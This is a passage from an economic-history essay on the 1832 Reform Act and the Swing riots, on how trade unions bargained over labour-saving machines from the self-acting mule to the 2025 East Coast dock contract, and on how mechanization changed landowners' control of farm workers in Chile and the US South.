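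Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the 22 March 1831 vote on the reform bill and found that violence in towns had some influence on how members voted, but violence in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings in favor of reform mattered more than either. Members whose counties stood to gain seats were also more likely to support the bill.

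Even after the election, the Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and Grey resigned in May 1832 when he could not get it past them. Protests broke out in the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North, the king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary, and the Tory lords gave way. Aidt and Franck think that Parliament would have reformed itself eventually without the Swing riots, but not in 1832.

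The Act gave the vote to men in the towns who occupied property worth £10 a year. In the counties, it gave the vote to tenants who paid £50 a year in rent, among others. The electorate grew from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. The laborers' attacks on threshing machines had thus led indirectly to more votes for tenant farmers, the class that owned the machines.

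### Why rulers might give away votes

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a theory of why an elite that fears the poor would share power instead of paying them. The poor can rarely organize a serious threat, and when they do, it soon passes. The elite can promise them money or cheaper bread, but once the danger is over it has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this. The right to vote is harder to take back, so the poor can trust that it will last.

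Suppose a revolt is worth 40 to the poor, after allowing for its dangers. In a year when they threaten to revolt, the rulers can pay them 10. In a quiet year the rulers pay nothing, whatever they promised before. If the poor had the vote, they would get 6 every year. A payment received a year from now is worth 0.9 times the same payment today, so one unit a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9.

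Democracy is therefore worth 6 now and 9 × 6 later, or 60 in all. A promise is worth 10 now, plus 9 × 10 multiplied by the chance of a new threat in any later year.

| Chance of a threat in any later year | Value of a promise | Value of democracy | Value of revolt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 60 | 40 | The promise fails, and the rulers must give the vote or face revolt |
| One-third | 40 | 60 | 40 | The poor are indifferent between the promise and revolt |
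| 0.8 | 82 | 60 | 40 | The promise is enough, and the rulers can keep the vote to themselves |

If the poor could rely on getting 10 every year, the promise would be worth 100 and nobody would revolt. The promise fails in the first row only because the poor expect the rulers to stop paying. In the last row the poor can threaten so often that the rulers have to keep paying. The rulers don't need to offer the full 10, because 4.9 in each year of threat is worth 40 to the poor. That would also cost the rulers less than democracy, assuming the rulers lose what the poor gain.

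Oddly, the theory implies that poor people who can threaten unrest all the time are less likely to win the vote than those who can do so only once in a generation. It also implies that a group being displaced by machines has its best chance of winning a lasting right while it can still threaten unrest.

The theory is hard to apply to 1832 because the people who rioted did not get the vote. Aidt and Franck argue that voters feared an alliance. The laborers had no organization and no clear political demands, but Radical speakers in London took up their cause, and educated leaders might have turned rural riots into a revolution. Giving the vote to the middle class removed these potential leaders. In the example, suppose that a revolt without such allies is worth only 20 to the laborers. Then even with a 0.2 chance of a new threat, a promise worth 28 is enough to keep them quiet, and the rulers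 never have to offer them the vote. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since it can now explain reforms whether or not the rioters get the vote.

### Reform as a way to pay for police

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, think the Whigs widened the vote much more to limit the king's power than out of fear of the poor. Parliament voted money for the army every year, but the king received a grant for life, the Civil List, which paid for much of the civil government. Ministers used it to reward loyal members of Parliament with pensions, contracts and jobs that involved no work. Country gentlemen therefore feared a royal police force more than a mob, and refused to allow professional police. London got a force in 1829, but in most other places landowners kept order themselves, serving as unpaid magistrates,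 riding in volunteer cavalry and paying into associations that prosecuted thieves and rioters.

The Swing riots made this system expensive. Spending on the volunteer cavalry rose about 220 percent in 1831, and a group of 21 prosecuting associations spent 74 percent more in 1830–31 than in 1833–34. According to Cox and colleagues, landowners near the riots moved toward the Whigs because they were tired of the cost. The Whigs then offered a package of reforms. The Civil List Act of 1831 put the king's civil spending under the control of the Commons. The Reform Act weakened the hold of the Crown and the great lords on elections, and an act of 1835 required 178 towns to set up police forces under elected councils. Taxpayers got the vote because they would be paying and because men with property were harder to intimidate.

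The Act took the vote away from so many poor men that the electorate shrank in a third of constituencies, which fits this account much better than any explanation based on concessions to the poor. The riots also seem to have helped bring the Whigs to power. The Whigs brought down the Tory government on 15 November 1830 with a motion to investigate the Civil List, and county members were more likely to support it if their counties had seen more riots.

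Cox and colleagues also point out that British crowds had rioted for eighty years without producing any matching interest in reform. In the parliamentary debates of 1830 to 1832, typically more than a fifth of speeches on reform mentioned the improper influence of the Crown and the lords, and well under a tenth mentioned disorder. I would not read too much into the speeches, since politicians who fear a crowd have good reason not to admit it.

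Grey told the House of Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution," while the king's brother, the Duke of Sussex, dismissed the danger as humbug.

A better objection is that only voters close to the riots changed sides. If the riots had revealed a real risk of revolution, voters far away could have read about them and become just as frightened. Burned haystacks and nights on cavalry duty were local burdens, so they explain a local effect more easily than fear of revolution does. But people often react more strongly to a fire they can see than to one they read about, which is enough for Aidt and Franck's interpretation to work.

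Studies of financial markets disagree about whether investors feared revolution before the Act. Cox and Saiegh found that investors did not sell British assets as they would have if they had expected the regime to fall. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that the yield on government bonds rose before the Act and dropped back as soon as it passed, which they take as a sign that investors had feared revolution.

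Cox and colleagues' last test compares police budgets in 147 towns that set up their first forces after 1835. Towns with an average number of Swing offenders nearby spent about 77 percent more per head on police than towns with none. Cox and colleagues argue that fear cannot explain this, because by then the Reform Act should have removed the threat of revolution. But the Act had left the rioters without a vote. A government that had won over the middle class would still have wanted police to deal with the laborers, so both theories predict the extra spending. The test also controls for little besides population, and the towns near the riots were mostly in southern wheat country.

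Each account probably describes some of the voters. Which one is right matters little for the laborers, because nobody offered them a share of power in either account.

### What the laborers got

The Whigs who passed the Reform Act also used troops to put down the riots. The courts passed 252 death sentences, although the authorities carried out few of them. Most farm laborers did not get the vote until 1884.

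In 1834 Parliament passed a harsher Poor Law, which aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get relief. The commission that prepared it had asked parishes what caused the riots. Low wages and unemployment were the cause given in 300 of the 410 answers, and agitators or beer shops in the rest. The new law may have cut the relief that had kept some parishes from rioting. In their 2018 brief, Caprettini and Voth reported that the link between machines and riots was weaker in parishes with more generous poor relief, though they called this evidence only suggestive.

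The laborers may have delayed mechanization. Hobsbawm thought them the most effective machine breakers, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. *Rage Against the Machines*, a working paper by Caprettini and Voth (2017), seemed to confirm this. It found that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed in riot areas "for decades thereafter." The 2018 brief repeated this finding and added that farmers near the riots also avoided other new machines.

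The finding of a decades-long delay does not appear in the article that Caprettini and Voth published in 2020, which deals only with the causes of the riots. It may still be correct, since the journal prints short papers and they may have left it out for lack of space, but it has no published support. Newspaper advertisements are also a doubtful way to measure the delay, because a farmer who had lived through the riots had good reason not to advertise a threshing machine.

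## How trade unions bargained over new machines

The farm laborers of 1830 had no union, and the law had banned the Luddites' unions. Workers who were able to organize openly could also bargain over who would run a new machine and who would share the savings.

Employers had to bargain with a union only if they still needed something from its members. In the wage example, the threat to buy a machine for 70 a day weakens the worker only if the employer can find somebody else to run it. A union therefore keeps much of its power when the machine requires the hand worker's skill. If outsiders can learn the job, a union may still keep it for its members by controlling who gets hired, as long as employers can't easily move the work to a nonunion plant. Some unions can also hold up a whole industry because its goods have to pass through a port or rail yard where their members work. The cotton workers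 who formed a union in Mississippi in 1965 had none of these advantages.

### The self-acting mule

By the 1820s steam or water power did part of the work of a spinning mule, but a skilled man still had to push its heavy carriage back and wind the yarn evenly. After Parliament legalized unions in 1824, the spinners struck. The mill owners responded by hiring the inventor Richard Roberts to build a mule that would do both tasks by itself, according to *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023). Roberts patented his first "self-acting" mule in 1825, but it failed. An improved version, patented in 1830, cost £12,000 to develop, according to Grace's Guide, a history of British engineering. By 1839 his firm had earned back only £7,000.

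Men remained the main operators of self-acting mules well into the twentieth century, according to Lazonick (2016) in *Innovative Enterprise or Sweatshop Economics*, and by the last decades of the nineteenth they had one of the best-organized and best-financed craft unions in Britain. Lazonick's account contradicts both Andrew Ure and Karl Marx. Ure, who championed the factory system, promoted the mule as a way to replace well-paid men with women and children. Marx, who hated the system, believed him and wrote that this had already happened by the 1840s.

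The machine had automated only some of the spinner's motions, and the rest still required an experienced worker's constant attention. The spinners, now called minders, also hired, trained, supervised and paid their own assistants, known as piecers. Union-negotiated lists set out in detail how much a minder earned for a given output. A mill owner who dismissed the minders would have had to find new operators and new supervisors at the same time. Most owners had a single factory and many competitors, so few could have withstood the disruption.

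Lazonick describes this system's division of gains as broadly equitable. That judgment fits the minders better than the piecers, since only some piecers could expect to become minders. The union kept its members in charge of the self-acting mule, but at a lower wage than they had earned before. Aurich and Dittmar show that pay for men on the old hand mules fell after the new machine arrived, and that jobs on the new machine paid less.

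Roberts's invention seems to have been part of a pattern. Aurich and Dittmar compared the number of strike reports in *The Times* from 1790 to 1850 with the number of patents granted in each industry and year. Each additional report was associated with 1.2 percent more patents across all industries and 2.3 percent more in textiles. The link in textiles became much stronger after 1824, when each report was associated with a further 7.6 percent. A boom can cause both strikes and inventions, but the link held after they accounted for wages and output. It was strong among patents of above-average quality but disappeared among the top 5 percent, so strikes seem to have produced useful improvements but few breakthroughs.

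After 1824, inventors also shifted their textile patents toward tasks whose workers had no union, and the relative pay of low-paid, unorganized workers, including women, rose. These results come from a preliminary draft, and newspaper reports reflect the attention strikes got as well as their number. Still, the results suggest that a strike can persuade employers to pay for a machine that will weaken the next strike. Roberts's machine did only part of the spinners' job, which limited the harm to them.

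Craft control may have caused problems later. Lazonick writes that British cotton firms ran into trouble when foreign rivals adopted machines that relied more on managers and less on skilled operators. Procter and Toms examine a broader version of this argument, that rules unions and employers agreed on in the late nineteenth century still limited managers' use of new technology in the 1960s.

### Printers and the Linotype

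American printers got a better deal than the spinners. In 1887, compositors, the printers who assemble type into pages, still picked out each letter by hand, much as they had in the sixteenth century. The Linotype cast whole lines of type from a keyboard, and its operator could do the work of four hand compositors. According to the economist George Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), about 7,500 of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904.

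Barnett first worked out how many jobs the machines could have destroyed. If each machine did the work of four compositors, 7,500 machines would replace 30,000 people. Many machines ran for two or three shifts, which raises the figure to 45,000. But operators worked eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked ten, which lowers it to 36,000.

The actual job loss was far smaller. In fifteen New York printing offices that had installed 293 typesetting machines by 1895, the number of regular printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine. Many hand compositors had become machine operators. Cheaper typesetting also let newspapers add pages and stop buying ready-made columns, which they had used to save money. Printers and publishers generally thought the newspapers that adopted the machine around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before.

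In 1888, when fewer than 100 typesetting machines existed, the International Typographical Union's convention recommended that local branches recognize the machines and try to have union members run them for the same pay as hand compositors. The next year, the union passed a rule requiring every office under its control to use "practical printers" as operators. It also pressed for an eight-hour day and for hourly pay, since nobody yet knew how much an operator could produce.

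Branches then made it easy for employers to comply. They accepted lower pay, on "learners' scales," for members still learning the keyboard, and several of the larger branches bought or rented machines for members to practice on. An employer who could get a trained operator from the union had little reason to hire outside it.

By 1904 the operators' hourly pay in the ten largest cities was about 20 percent above what hand compositors had earned in 1891, but their day was two hours shorter, so they took home roughly the same amount. The publishers had not fought hard against the shorter day, because the machines gave them extra capacity in the last hours before a paper went to press, when they needed it most. More than 90 percent of the operators and mechanics counted in the union's own survey were union members.

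Older compositors who could not work the Linotype fast enough moved to small towns that still set type by hand, or left the trade. The worst years for printers were 1894 to 1896, when a depression coincided with the machine's fastest spread. The union paid no unemployment benefit, so members shared their work, and branches in several cities limited everybody to five days a week. In Kansas, printers used political influence to keep the machine out of the state printing office for a time. Elsewhere direct opposition was rare, because the national union discouraged it and could refuse to authorize a strike.

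Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the outcome to the union's strength. Barnett thought the machine mattered more. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Nonunion offices, which could hire anyone, also chose printers, as did offices in other countries. An operator needed nearly everything a hand compositor knew and had to use it faster. On this view, the union's achievement was to give its members the chance to show that they were the most profitable people for the job.

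That explains why employers wanted printers, but not why they got the displaced men. Until 1903 the union kept apprentices almost entirely off the machines, though apprentices learned the keyboard much more easily than these men. The union would not have needed this rule if skill alone had decided who ran the machines. Barnett also points out that women never replaced men at the keyboard. They made up about 15 percent of American printers and compositors in 1900 but only 5 percent of machine operators in 1904. The economist John Commons took the absence of women as proof that the union had kept them out, and the figures fit that explanation just as well.

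### Bottle blowers and stonecutters

The Glass Bottle Blowers' Association successfully followed the printers' policy with its first machine. By 1898 many fruit-jar factories had semi-automatic machines, and that year the union accepted them in return for control over the men who ran them. Operators' pay was poor at first, but by 1905 skilled operators earned as much as hand blowers. The union had 67 percent of the country's bottle blowers in 1896, and by 1907 it had 88 percent of the skilled workers in the trade, including machine operators.

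The Owens machine, which spread from 1905, sucked molten glass from the furnace and formed the bottle without any skilled help. In 1906 the Owens company put the labor cost of 144 pint beer bottles at 10 cents by machine and $1.47 by hand. By 1917 one machine could make as many bottles as 54 hand blowers.

The union tried to spread the remaining hand work over three shifts, and it eventually persuaded employers to take fewer apprentices. It did not ask for its members to run the Owens machines. A hand blower earned about seven dollars a day and an unskilled machine attendant 20 cents an hour, and there were too few attendants' jobs to employ many blowers. Employed members paid 6 percent of their earnings into a relief fund, which gave unemployed married men seven dollars a week.

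Employers wanted wage cuts, arguing that a new machine loses money while its makers are still improving it and that high wages for hand work let it survive that stage. This is close to Allen's explanation of how the power loom caught on. The union's leaders did not believe that cheaper labor would stop the Owens machine, but in 1909, with 3,000 blowers out of work, they feared that employers would abandon national bargaining. They accepted cuts in 1909, 1912 and 1914, mostly on the kinds of bottle that the machine already made. Even cutting the whole cost of hand labor by a third would have left it at nearly a dollar, compared with 10 cents by machine, which helps explain why the cuts saved few jobs.

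In 1905 the bottle trade employed about 10,000 skilled workers, counting apprentices. In 1924 it had about 1,000 hand blowers, 300 operators of semi-automatic machines and 1,500 attendants on automatic ones, and it made 50 percent more bottles. Blowers still earned about seven dollars a day, as they had in 1907, while most American workers' wages had more than doubled. National prohibition of alcohol, which began in 1920, cut bottle production by a quarter, but most of the jobs had already gone by 1917.

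Chicago's stonecutters tried to stop the mechanical planer, which could shape building stone as fast as seven or eight people with chisels. In 1896 their union won an agreement that stonecutters would gradually take over the planers and that the machines would run only eight hours a day. In return the union promised to keep out stone cut in other cities. In 1898 it struck for ten weeks and won a rule of two hand cutters for every single planer. From June 1899 it refused to work in any yard that used a planer, and the city's planers stood idle until after a general building dispute in 1900.

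The ban did not last, and neither did similar rules elsewhere, because contractors could buy stone cut by machine at the quarries or hire nonunion men. By 1915 probably half of the country's stonecutters had left the trade. The wages of those who remained still rose almost as fast as wages in similar trades, because the other building unions backed their rates.

| Machine | Hand workers it could replace | Did demand grow? | Did it use the old skill? | What happened to the hand workers |
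|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 per operator | Yes, a lot | Yes | Few left the trade; the working day fell from ten hours to eight |
| Semi-automatic jar machine | Relatively few | Yes, a lot | Partly | Few left the trade; hand pay and hours improved |
| Stone planer | 7 or 8 per machine | No | A little | About half left the trade; pay nearly kept up |
| Owens bottle machine | 54 per machine by 1917 | Yes, by about half | No | Most left the trade; pay stood still |

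From these cases Barnett concluded that unions could do much more for the wages of members who kept their jobs than for the number of jobs, which depended on the machine and the market. He added that unions mainly wanted to maintain pay and conditions, and worried about displaced members chiefly when those members might undercut the rest. Four machines are a small sample, but the unions in these trades were among the oldest and strongest in the United States, so weaker unions probably achieved less.

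### Coal and the West Coast docks

After the Second World War, some American unions asked for payment in return for accepting machines. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, had argued for decades that a few well-paid miners were better than many poor ones. In March 1950 he signed an agreement that left the main coal operators free to mechanize and required them to pay 30 cents into the union's welfare and retirement fund for every ton they mined. The rate rose to 40 cents in 1952. The fund paid pensions of $100 a month and gave miners and their families medical care, and in the mid-1950s it opened ten hospitals in Appalachia.

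Employers paid the fund by the ton, so its income depended on how much coal they dug, not on how many miners they employed. American bituminous mines, which produced most of the country's coal, dug about 516 million tons in 1950 and 416 million in 1960. At each year's rate, the fund would have received about $155 million in 1950 and $166 million in 1960 if every operator had paid in full, but many small mines paid less than they owed or nothing. Over the same period the number of miners fell from about 416,000 to 169,000.

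Machines caused only part of this loss. Demand for coal was also falling as railroads switched to diesel and households to oil and gas. If output per miner had stayed the same, the fall in production would have reduced employment to about 335,000. The other 166,000 lost jobs, about two-thirds of the total, disappeared because each remaining miner produced more coal. Coal-loading machines, surface mining and the closing of the least productive pits all contributed to that increase.

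The agreement served miners who kept their jobs and those already close to retirement. A man who lost his job in his forties generally had too few years of service for a pension. In the early 1960s the fund also withdrew medical care from miners who had been out of work for more than a year. Black miners in southern Appalachia did worst, because companies had kept them in hand loading, the job the machines took over. In 1971 a federal judge found that the fund had left large sums in accounts that paid no interest, at a bank the union owned.

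Displaced miners could still vote, and their states' politicians had their own reasons to ask Washington for help. From 1960 the governors of the Appalachian states lobbied together for federal aid, and in 1965 they, rather than the union, won the creation of the Appalachian Regional Commission by Congress. The commission spent most of its early money on highways. Unlike the union's fund, which paid individuals for past work, it could benefit a county whether or not any of the people there had been miners.

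The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union could ask for more on the West Coast docks because it had effectively controlled who got work there since a strike in 1934. It had used this control to win rules on the size of work gangs and the weight of each load. Some of these rules required two sets of people to handle the same cargo. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the union gave up many of them. In return, employers paid $29 million over five and a half years and promised not to lay off any fully registered docker. If machines reduced the work, these men would still receive pay for 35 hours a week. A docker who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920.

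Partially registered dockers, known as B men, had no such guarantee, and neither did the casual workers who filled in on busy days. As in the coalfields, the bargain favored people whose position was already secure. Cargo grew so fast in the 1960s that employers hardly had to use the pay guarantee. Many dockers came to think they had given up the work rules for too little, and in 1971 they began a 134-day strike.

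That strike was possible because the dock agreement, unlike the coal agreement, did not weaken the union's hold on employers. Suppose 50 dockers unload 1,000 tons a day by hand, and 10 dockers unload 5,000 tons a day once the goods come in containers. Jobs have fallen by 80 percent, but a strike now holds up 500 tons a day for each docker instead of 20. A coal user whose supplier is on strike can buy from a nonunion mine or burn oil. An importer can try another port, but a strike by a union that covers the whole coast closes most of the other ports too.

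### The East Coast dockers' contract

The dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belong to a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association. On 1 October 2024 they walked out at ports from Maine to Texas in their first coastwide strike since 1977. It lasted three days. Employers offered to raise wages by 62 percent over six years, which would take the top basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour, and the two sides put off the dispute about automation until January.

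The timing helped the union. A presidential election was five weeks away, and Joe Biden declined to use his legal power to order the dockers back to work for 80 days. Donald Trump, who won the election, sided with the union in December, saying that the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. The two sides reached a deal on 8 January 2025, and almost 99 percent of voting members approved it in February.

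The contract bans fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that runs without human involvement. Terminals can add semi-automated cranes, but they must hire dockers to go with them. This hiring rule resembles the Chicago stonecutters' demand for a fixed number of cutters per planer. The stonecutters lost because planed stone could come in from elsewhere, whereas cargo imported to New York has to go through a port. The West Coast union instead gave employers the right to automate terminals in 2008, in exchange for benefits and a claim on the maintenance work.

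The contract's rules on automation remain in force until 30 September 2030. They protect current members well, but whether they protect jobs in the long run depends on shippers, who can send some cargo through Canada, Mexico or the West Coast instead. Politicians' support is also less dependable than control of a port. Trump risked little by backing the union in December 2024, and another president might side with importers.

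### Did technology or the law weaken the unions?

American unions lost members as the factories, mines and docks where they had been strongest declined, so mechanization is a plausible cause of workers' loss of bargaining power. Bivens and Zipperer (2024) reject this explanation in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank partly funded by unions. They argue that governments weakened workers by failing to protect the right to organize, letting inflation erode the minimum wage and tolerating high unemployment, and that blaming technology excuses the people who made those choices.

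Their main evidence is about timing. If new technology weakened workers, they should do worst when it spreads fastest. Growth in output per hour, economists' usual measure of technical progress, jumped in the late 1990s as businesses took up the internet. Yet workers did better in those years than they had for decades, because unemployment was low enough to make employers compete for them. From 1979 until then, productivity had grown more slowly and typical workers' pay had done worse.

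Bivens and Zipperer also give an example from the mid-2010s, when employers used software to reject job applicants who had been unemployed for more than six months. Some people proposed banning the practice, but a ban would have helped some jobless people at the expense of others, because there were too few jobs. When unemployment fell later in the decade, long-term unemployment fell even faster.

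This is good evidence that technology need not hurt workers in general, but it is weaker evidence about unions. The late 1990s were good for wages, yet the unions' share of private-sector workers kept shrinking. Output per hour is also a poor measure of how a machine affects bargaining. A machine can badly weaken one group of workers with little effect on national productivity, and in the wage example it lowers pay even if the employer never buys it. Bivens and Zipperer accept that employers with too much power can use technology to take a larger share, but they disagree with their opponents about which cause is more basic.

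Printers and bottle blowers both had strong national unions under the same American laws at about the same time, but the printers kept their jobs and the blowers lost most of theirs. The law cannot explain this difference. The blowers' union still included nearly all the skilled workers who were left. The machine reduced the number of union jobs without making the remaining workers less willing to join.

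Unions also declined nationally because most of the people who might once have worked in a unionized mine or factory found jobs in shops, offices, hospitals and warehouses that unions never organized. American employers can campaign hard against a union before workers vote on it, and the penalties for illegally firing its supporters are small. Sweden has more industrial robots per factory worker than the United States, yet about two-thirds of its employees belong to unions. Swedish unions administer most unemployment insurance, which gives people a reason to join and to stay when they lose a job. Machines explain much of the job loss in particular unionized trades, but law and policy probably explain most of the failure to organize the jobs that replaced them.

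Mechanization and union law also affect each other. Byambasuren's German study suggests that strong unions can limit the damage a machine does to workers, so a law that weakens unions also makes machines more harmful. Union law can also encourage mechanization, as the strikes of the 1820s show. When Parliament legalized unions, spinners had a better chance of stopping the mills, which gave mill owners a reason to pay for a machine that might replace the spinners.

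## Why landowners stopped needing to control farm workers

Being hard to replace helped printers and dockworkers, but it often hurt farm workers on large estates. Landowners who needed hundreds of cheap workers at harvest had a reason to stop them from leaving, voting freely or getting help from others, and in much of the world they had enough power to do so. When machines replaced these workers, landowners no longer had that reason to control them.

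### What a landowner gains from workers with no alternative

In the earlier wage example, a worker who produces 100 a day and could get 40 elsewhere earns 70, which leaves the employer 30. Suppose the employer is a landowner and the government starts paying 60 a day to people without work. The wage rises to 80 and the landowner keeps only 20. An owner with 500 workers would lose 5,000 a day, and would put effort into blocking the law.

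If a machine does the work for 30, the landowner keeps 70 without hiring anybody, and the benefit costs the landowner nothing except taxes. If the machine costs 70, the landowner can threaten to replace workers but still hires them, at a wage of 55. The benefit would raise that wage to 65, so the landowner would lose 10 per worker. Landowners therefore have this reason to oppose the benefit until they stop hiring.

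Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) gave the classic account of how landowners' need to control farm workers shapes governments. As Samuels and Thomson (2020) summarize it in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, lords needed peasants to work the land and peasants needed lords for security, but lords had to keep peasants from slacking or leaving. Lords therefore favored governments that held down farm wages, let landowners keep order by force, and offered no services that could replace a landlord's favors. Moore's route to democracy required farming that no longer relied on repression.

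Moore had coerced labor in mind. Later scholars widened the idea to labor-dependent agriculture, in which landowners rely on many landless workers or tenants, coerced or not. The narrow version has not held up well. *Landowners and Democracy* (Albertus 2017) lists landowners with repressive labor systems who helped to democratize Chile and Uruguay, and others who stayed out of authoritarian coalitions in Ecuador, Mexico and Paraguay. The evidence for the wider version is better, at least until the 1970s.

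### Votes that came with the land in Chile

Where voting was public, landowners could control their workers' votes, so they did not always need to deny them the franchise. David Ricardo complained in 1824 that "it is not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord." Bismarck supported a wide franchise in Germany in 1871 partly because he expected landlords to control rural voters and so offset the votes of workers in the towns. When Chile gave the vote to all literate men in 1874, some progressives opposed it because they too expected landlords to control rural voters.

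*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why employing workers gives a landlord control over their votes. A landlord cannot watch every worker all day, so the landlord offers somewhat more than workers could get elsewhere. Workers then have a reason to make an effort, because they would lose this premium if they were fired. The landlord already pays the premium to get the work done, and can use the threat of withdrawing it to get their votes as well.

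Suppose a worker values their job at 30 more than the best alternative, and voting for their preferred party at 10. If the landlord can find out how people voted, the worker will vote as told, because disobeying would mean losing 30 to gain 10. The landlord can then deliver the vote to a party in return for money, office or helpful policies. If the job is worth only 5 more than the alternative, the worker will vote as told only for extra pay, which in Baland and Robinson's model would cost the landlord more than the vote brings in.

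A worker who loses the job altogether is poorer but can vote freely, since the landlord has nothing left to take away. (This assumes that the worker does not simply move to another estate, where another landlord would have the same hold.)

In Chile before 1958, each party printed its own ballot papers. A Socialist voter had to ask for the Socialist ballot, so it was easy to learn how people voted. Only people who could read and write could register, so large landowners taught their resident workers, known as *inquilinos*, to sign their names, and went with them to the polls. The *inquilinos* were poor, but most were better off than the migrant laborers they would have become if expelled. A law of 31 May 1958 introduced a single official ballot that listed every party.

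Baland and Robinson compared the congressional elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties' share fell most in the province of Colchagua, from 70.2 to 22.5 percent. Because these parties lost ground across the country, the comparison between municipalities matters more. The right lost 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more *inquilinos* than the median, and 16.2 points elsewhere. In 1957 a municipality with 14 more *inquilinos* per 100 voters gave the right about 6 points more of its vote, a difference that had disappeared by 1965.

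Nobody recorded how many *inquilinos* had registered to vote, so Baland and Robinson tried six sets of assumptions. The results are mostly consistent, but they weaken when the estimates allow each province its own trend. The Christian Democrats, a new centrist party that appealed to rural voters, also grew quickly in these years, so part of the swing may be due to the new party as well as the secret ballot.

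A law introducing the secret ballot, not mechanization, freed these workers' votes. Most of them kept their jobs, as the number of *inquilinos* fell by only about 8 percent over the period. Mechanization can also free workers' votes, but it does so by taking away their jobs, so the secret ballot is much better for them.

The model also implies that land loses value when the ballot becomes secret, because its price had included control over workers' votes. Landowners with workers to control therefore had a financial reason to defend public voting.

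### Paternalism on the cotton plantations

In the cotton regions of the US South, most Black workers could not vote before the 1960s, so planters had few Black votes to control. But planters needed workers to plant, weed and pick by hand on many small plots, where supervision was expensive. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that planters solved this problem with paternalism, giving workers protection and favors in return for loyalty and cheap labor.

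In *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, Alston and Ferrie (1993) describe paternalism as an unwritten contract. The planter offered credit, medical help and protection from violence and hostile courts, and in return the worker worked reliably and stayed. Planters could offer this protection with little effort because workers had so few rights. In *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, Alston and Ferrie (1985) note that state discrimination made a planter's protection more valuable, and that planters helped maintain that discrimination.

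A federal pension or unemployment benefit would have given workers some of what they depended on planters for. Southern members of Congress were in a good position to block such benefits. The South elected almost only Democrats, who often kept their seats for decades, and Congress gave the chairs of its powerful committees to its longest-serving members.

The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers from old-age and unemployment insurance. According to Alston and Ferrie, southerners wanted to exclude hired laborers as well as tenants and sharecroppers, partly in case somebody later reclassified sharecroppers as laborers. State-run relief worried them less, since a state could keep its own payments low. In 1934 aid to mothers averaged $19.68 per recipient in the southern states that paid it and $25.82 elsewhere. Louisiana and Georgia were later among the first states to refuse aid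 to a mother with children aged seven or older if officials presumed that she could work in the fields.

Planters welcomed the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, the New Deal agency that paid farmers to grow less, because it left decisions largely to local landowners. They objected to the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to struggling tenants, set up cooperatives and pressed for better tenancy contracts. In 1943 planters and their representatives in Congress secured drastic cuts to the agency's programs that threatened them most.

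Not everyone accepts this reading of why Congress excluded farm workers from Social Security in 1935. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau said that including them would cause administrative problems. Alston and Ferrie reply that employers could have bought stamps for each worker's book, as British farmers began to do in 1936. Congress took no recorded vote on the exclusion, so we can't count how many members wanted it. Racism alone doesn't explain the exclusion well, because it affected more white workers than Black workers.

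The historian J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing Alston and Ferrie's later book for the Independent Institute, thinks a simple wish for low wages would explain most of the same behavior. Nobody knows how generous planters were or how many workers they helped. California's large growers employed migrants without any paternalism and fought government interference just as hard. This is a good objection to the idea of an unwritten contract, but it weakens the argument about machines much less, because planters feared losing workers, whether loyal or merely cheap, only while they needed a lot of them.

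### The cotton picker and the end of the resistance

Inventors took decades to build a machine that could imitate a cotton picker's hands. The Rust brothers produced their first one in 1935, and many people expected it to revolutionize cotton farming, but it had repeated problems. In 1944, a plantation near Clarksdale, Mississippi, harvested what Time magazine called the first commercial cotton crop produced entirely by machine, from planting to baling. Planters still needed hand labor for weeding until chemical weedkillers improved, so those who bought mechanical pickers could not yet dismiss all their workers.

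| Year | Cotton harvest | Farm workers and federal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | The Rust brothers build their first picker | The Social Security Act leaves farm workers out |
| 1943–1944 | First commercial crop grown and picked entirely by machine | Congress cuts the Farm Security Administration's programs |
| 1950–1956 | Machines spread but still pick a minority of the crop | Congress brings farm workers into Social Security in three steps |
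| 1960 | Machines pick 42 percent | |
| 1964–1965 | Machines spread quickly | Congress creates a permanent food stamp program, Medicare and Medicaid |
| 1969 | Machines pick 96 percent | |

The 1969 figure comes from an International Harvester manager quoted in Invention & Technology. Some plantations mechanized very quickly. The owners of the Wilson plantation in Arkansas told Alston and Ferrie that it mechanized in little more than a year in the early 1960s and cut its workforce from 10,000 to 100.

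Alston and Ferrie (1999) date the end of planters' resistance to public welfare to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when mechanical pickers and weedkillers together removed the need for a large resident workforce. Planters then had nothing to gain from paternalism and could pass its costs to the taxpayer. Collins, in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, a review of their book, adds that planters may have had a reason to encourage public welfare, since it would relieve them of obligations to old and poor workers. Southerners still held many of the important committee chairs when Congress passed Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programs. Alston and Ferrie take this as a sign that the planters' representatives had changed their minds, because they still had the power to block bills.

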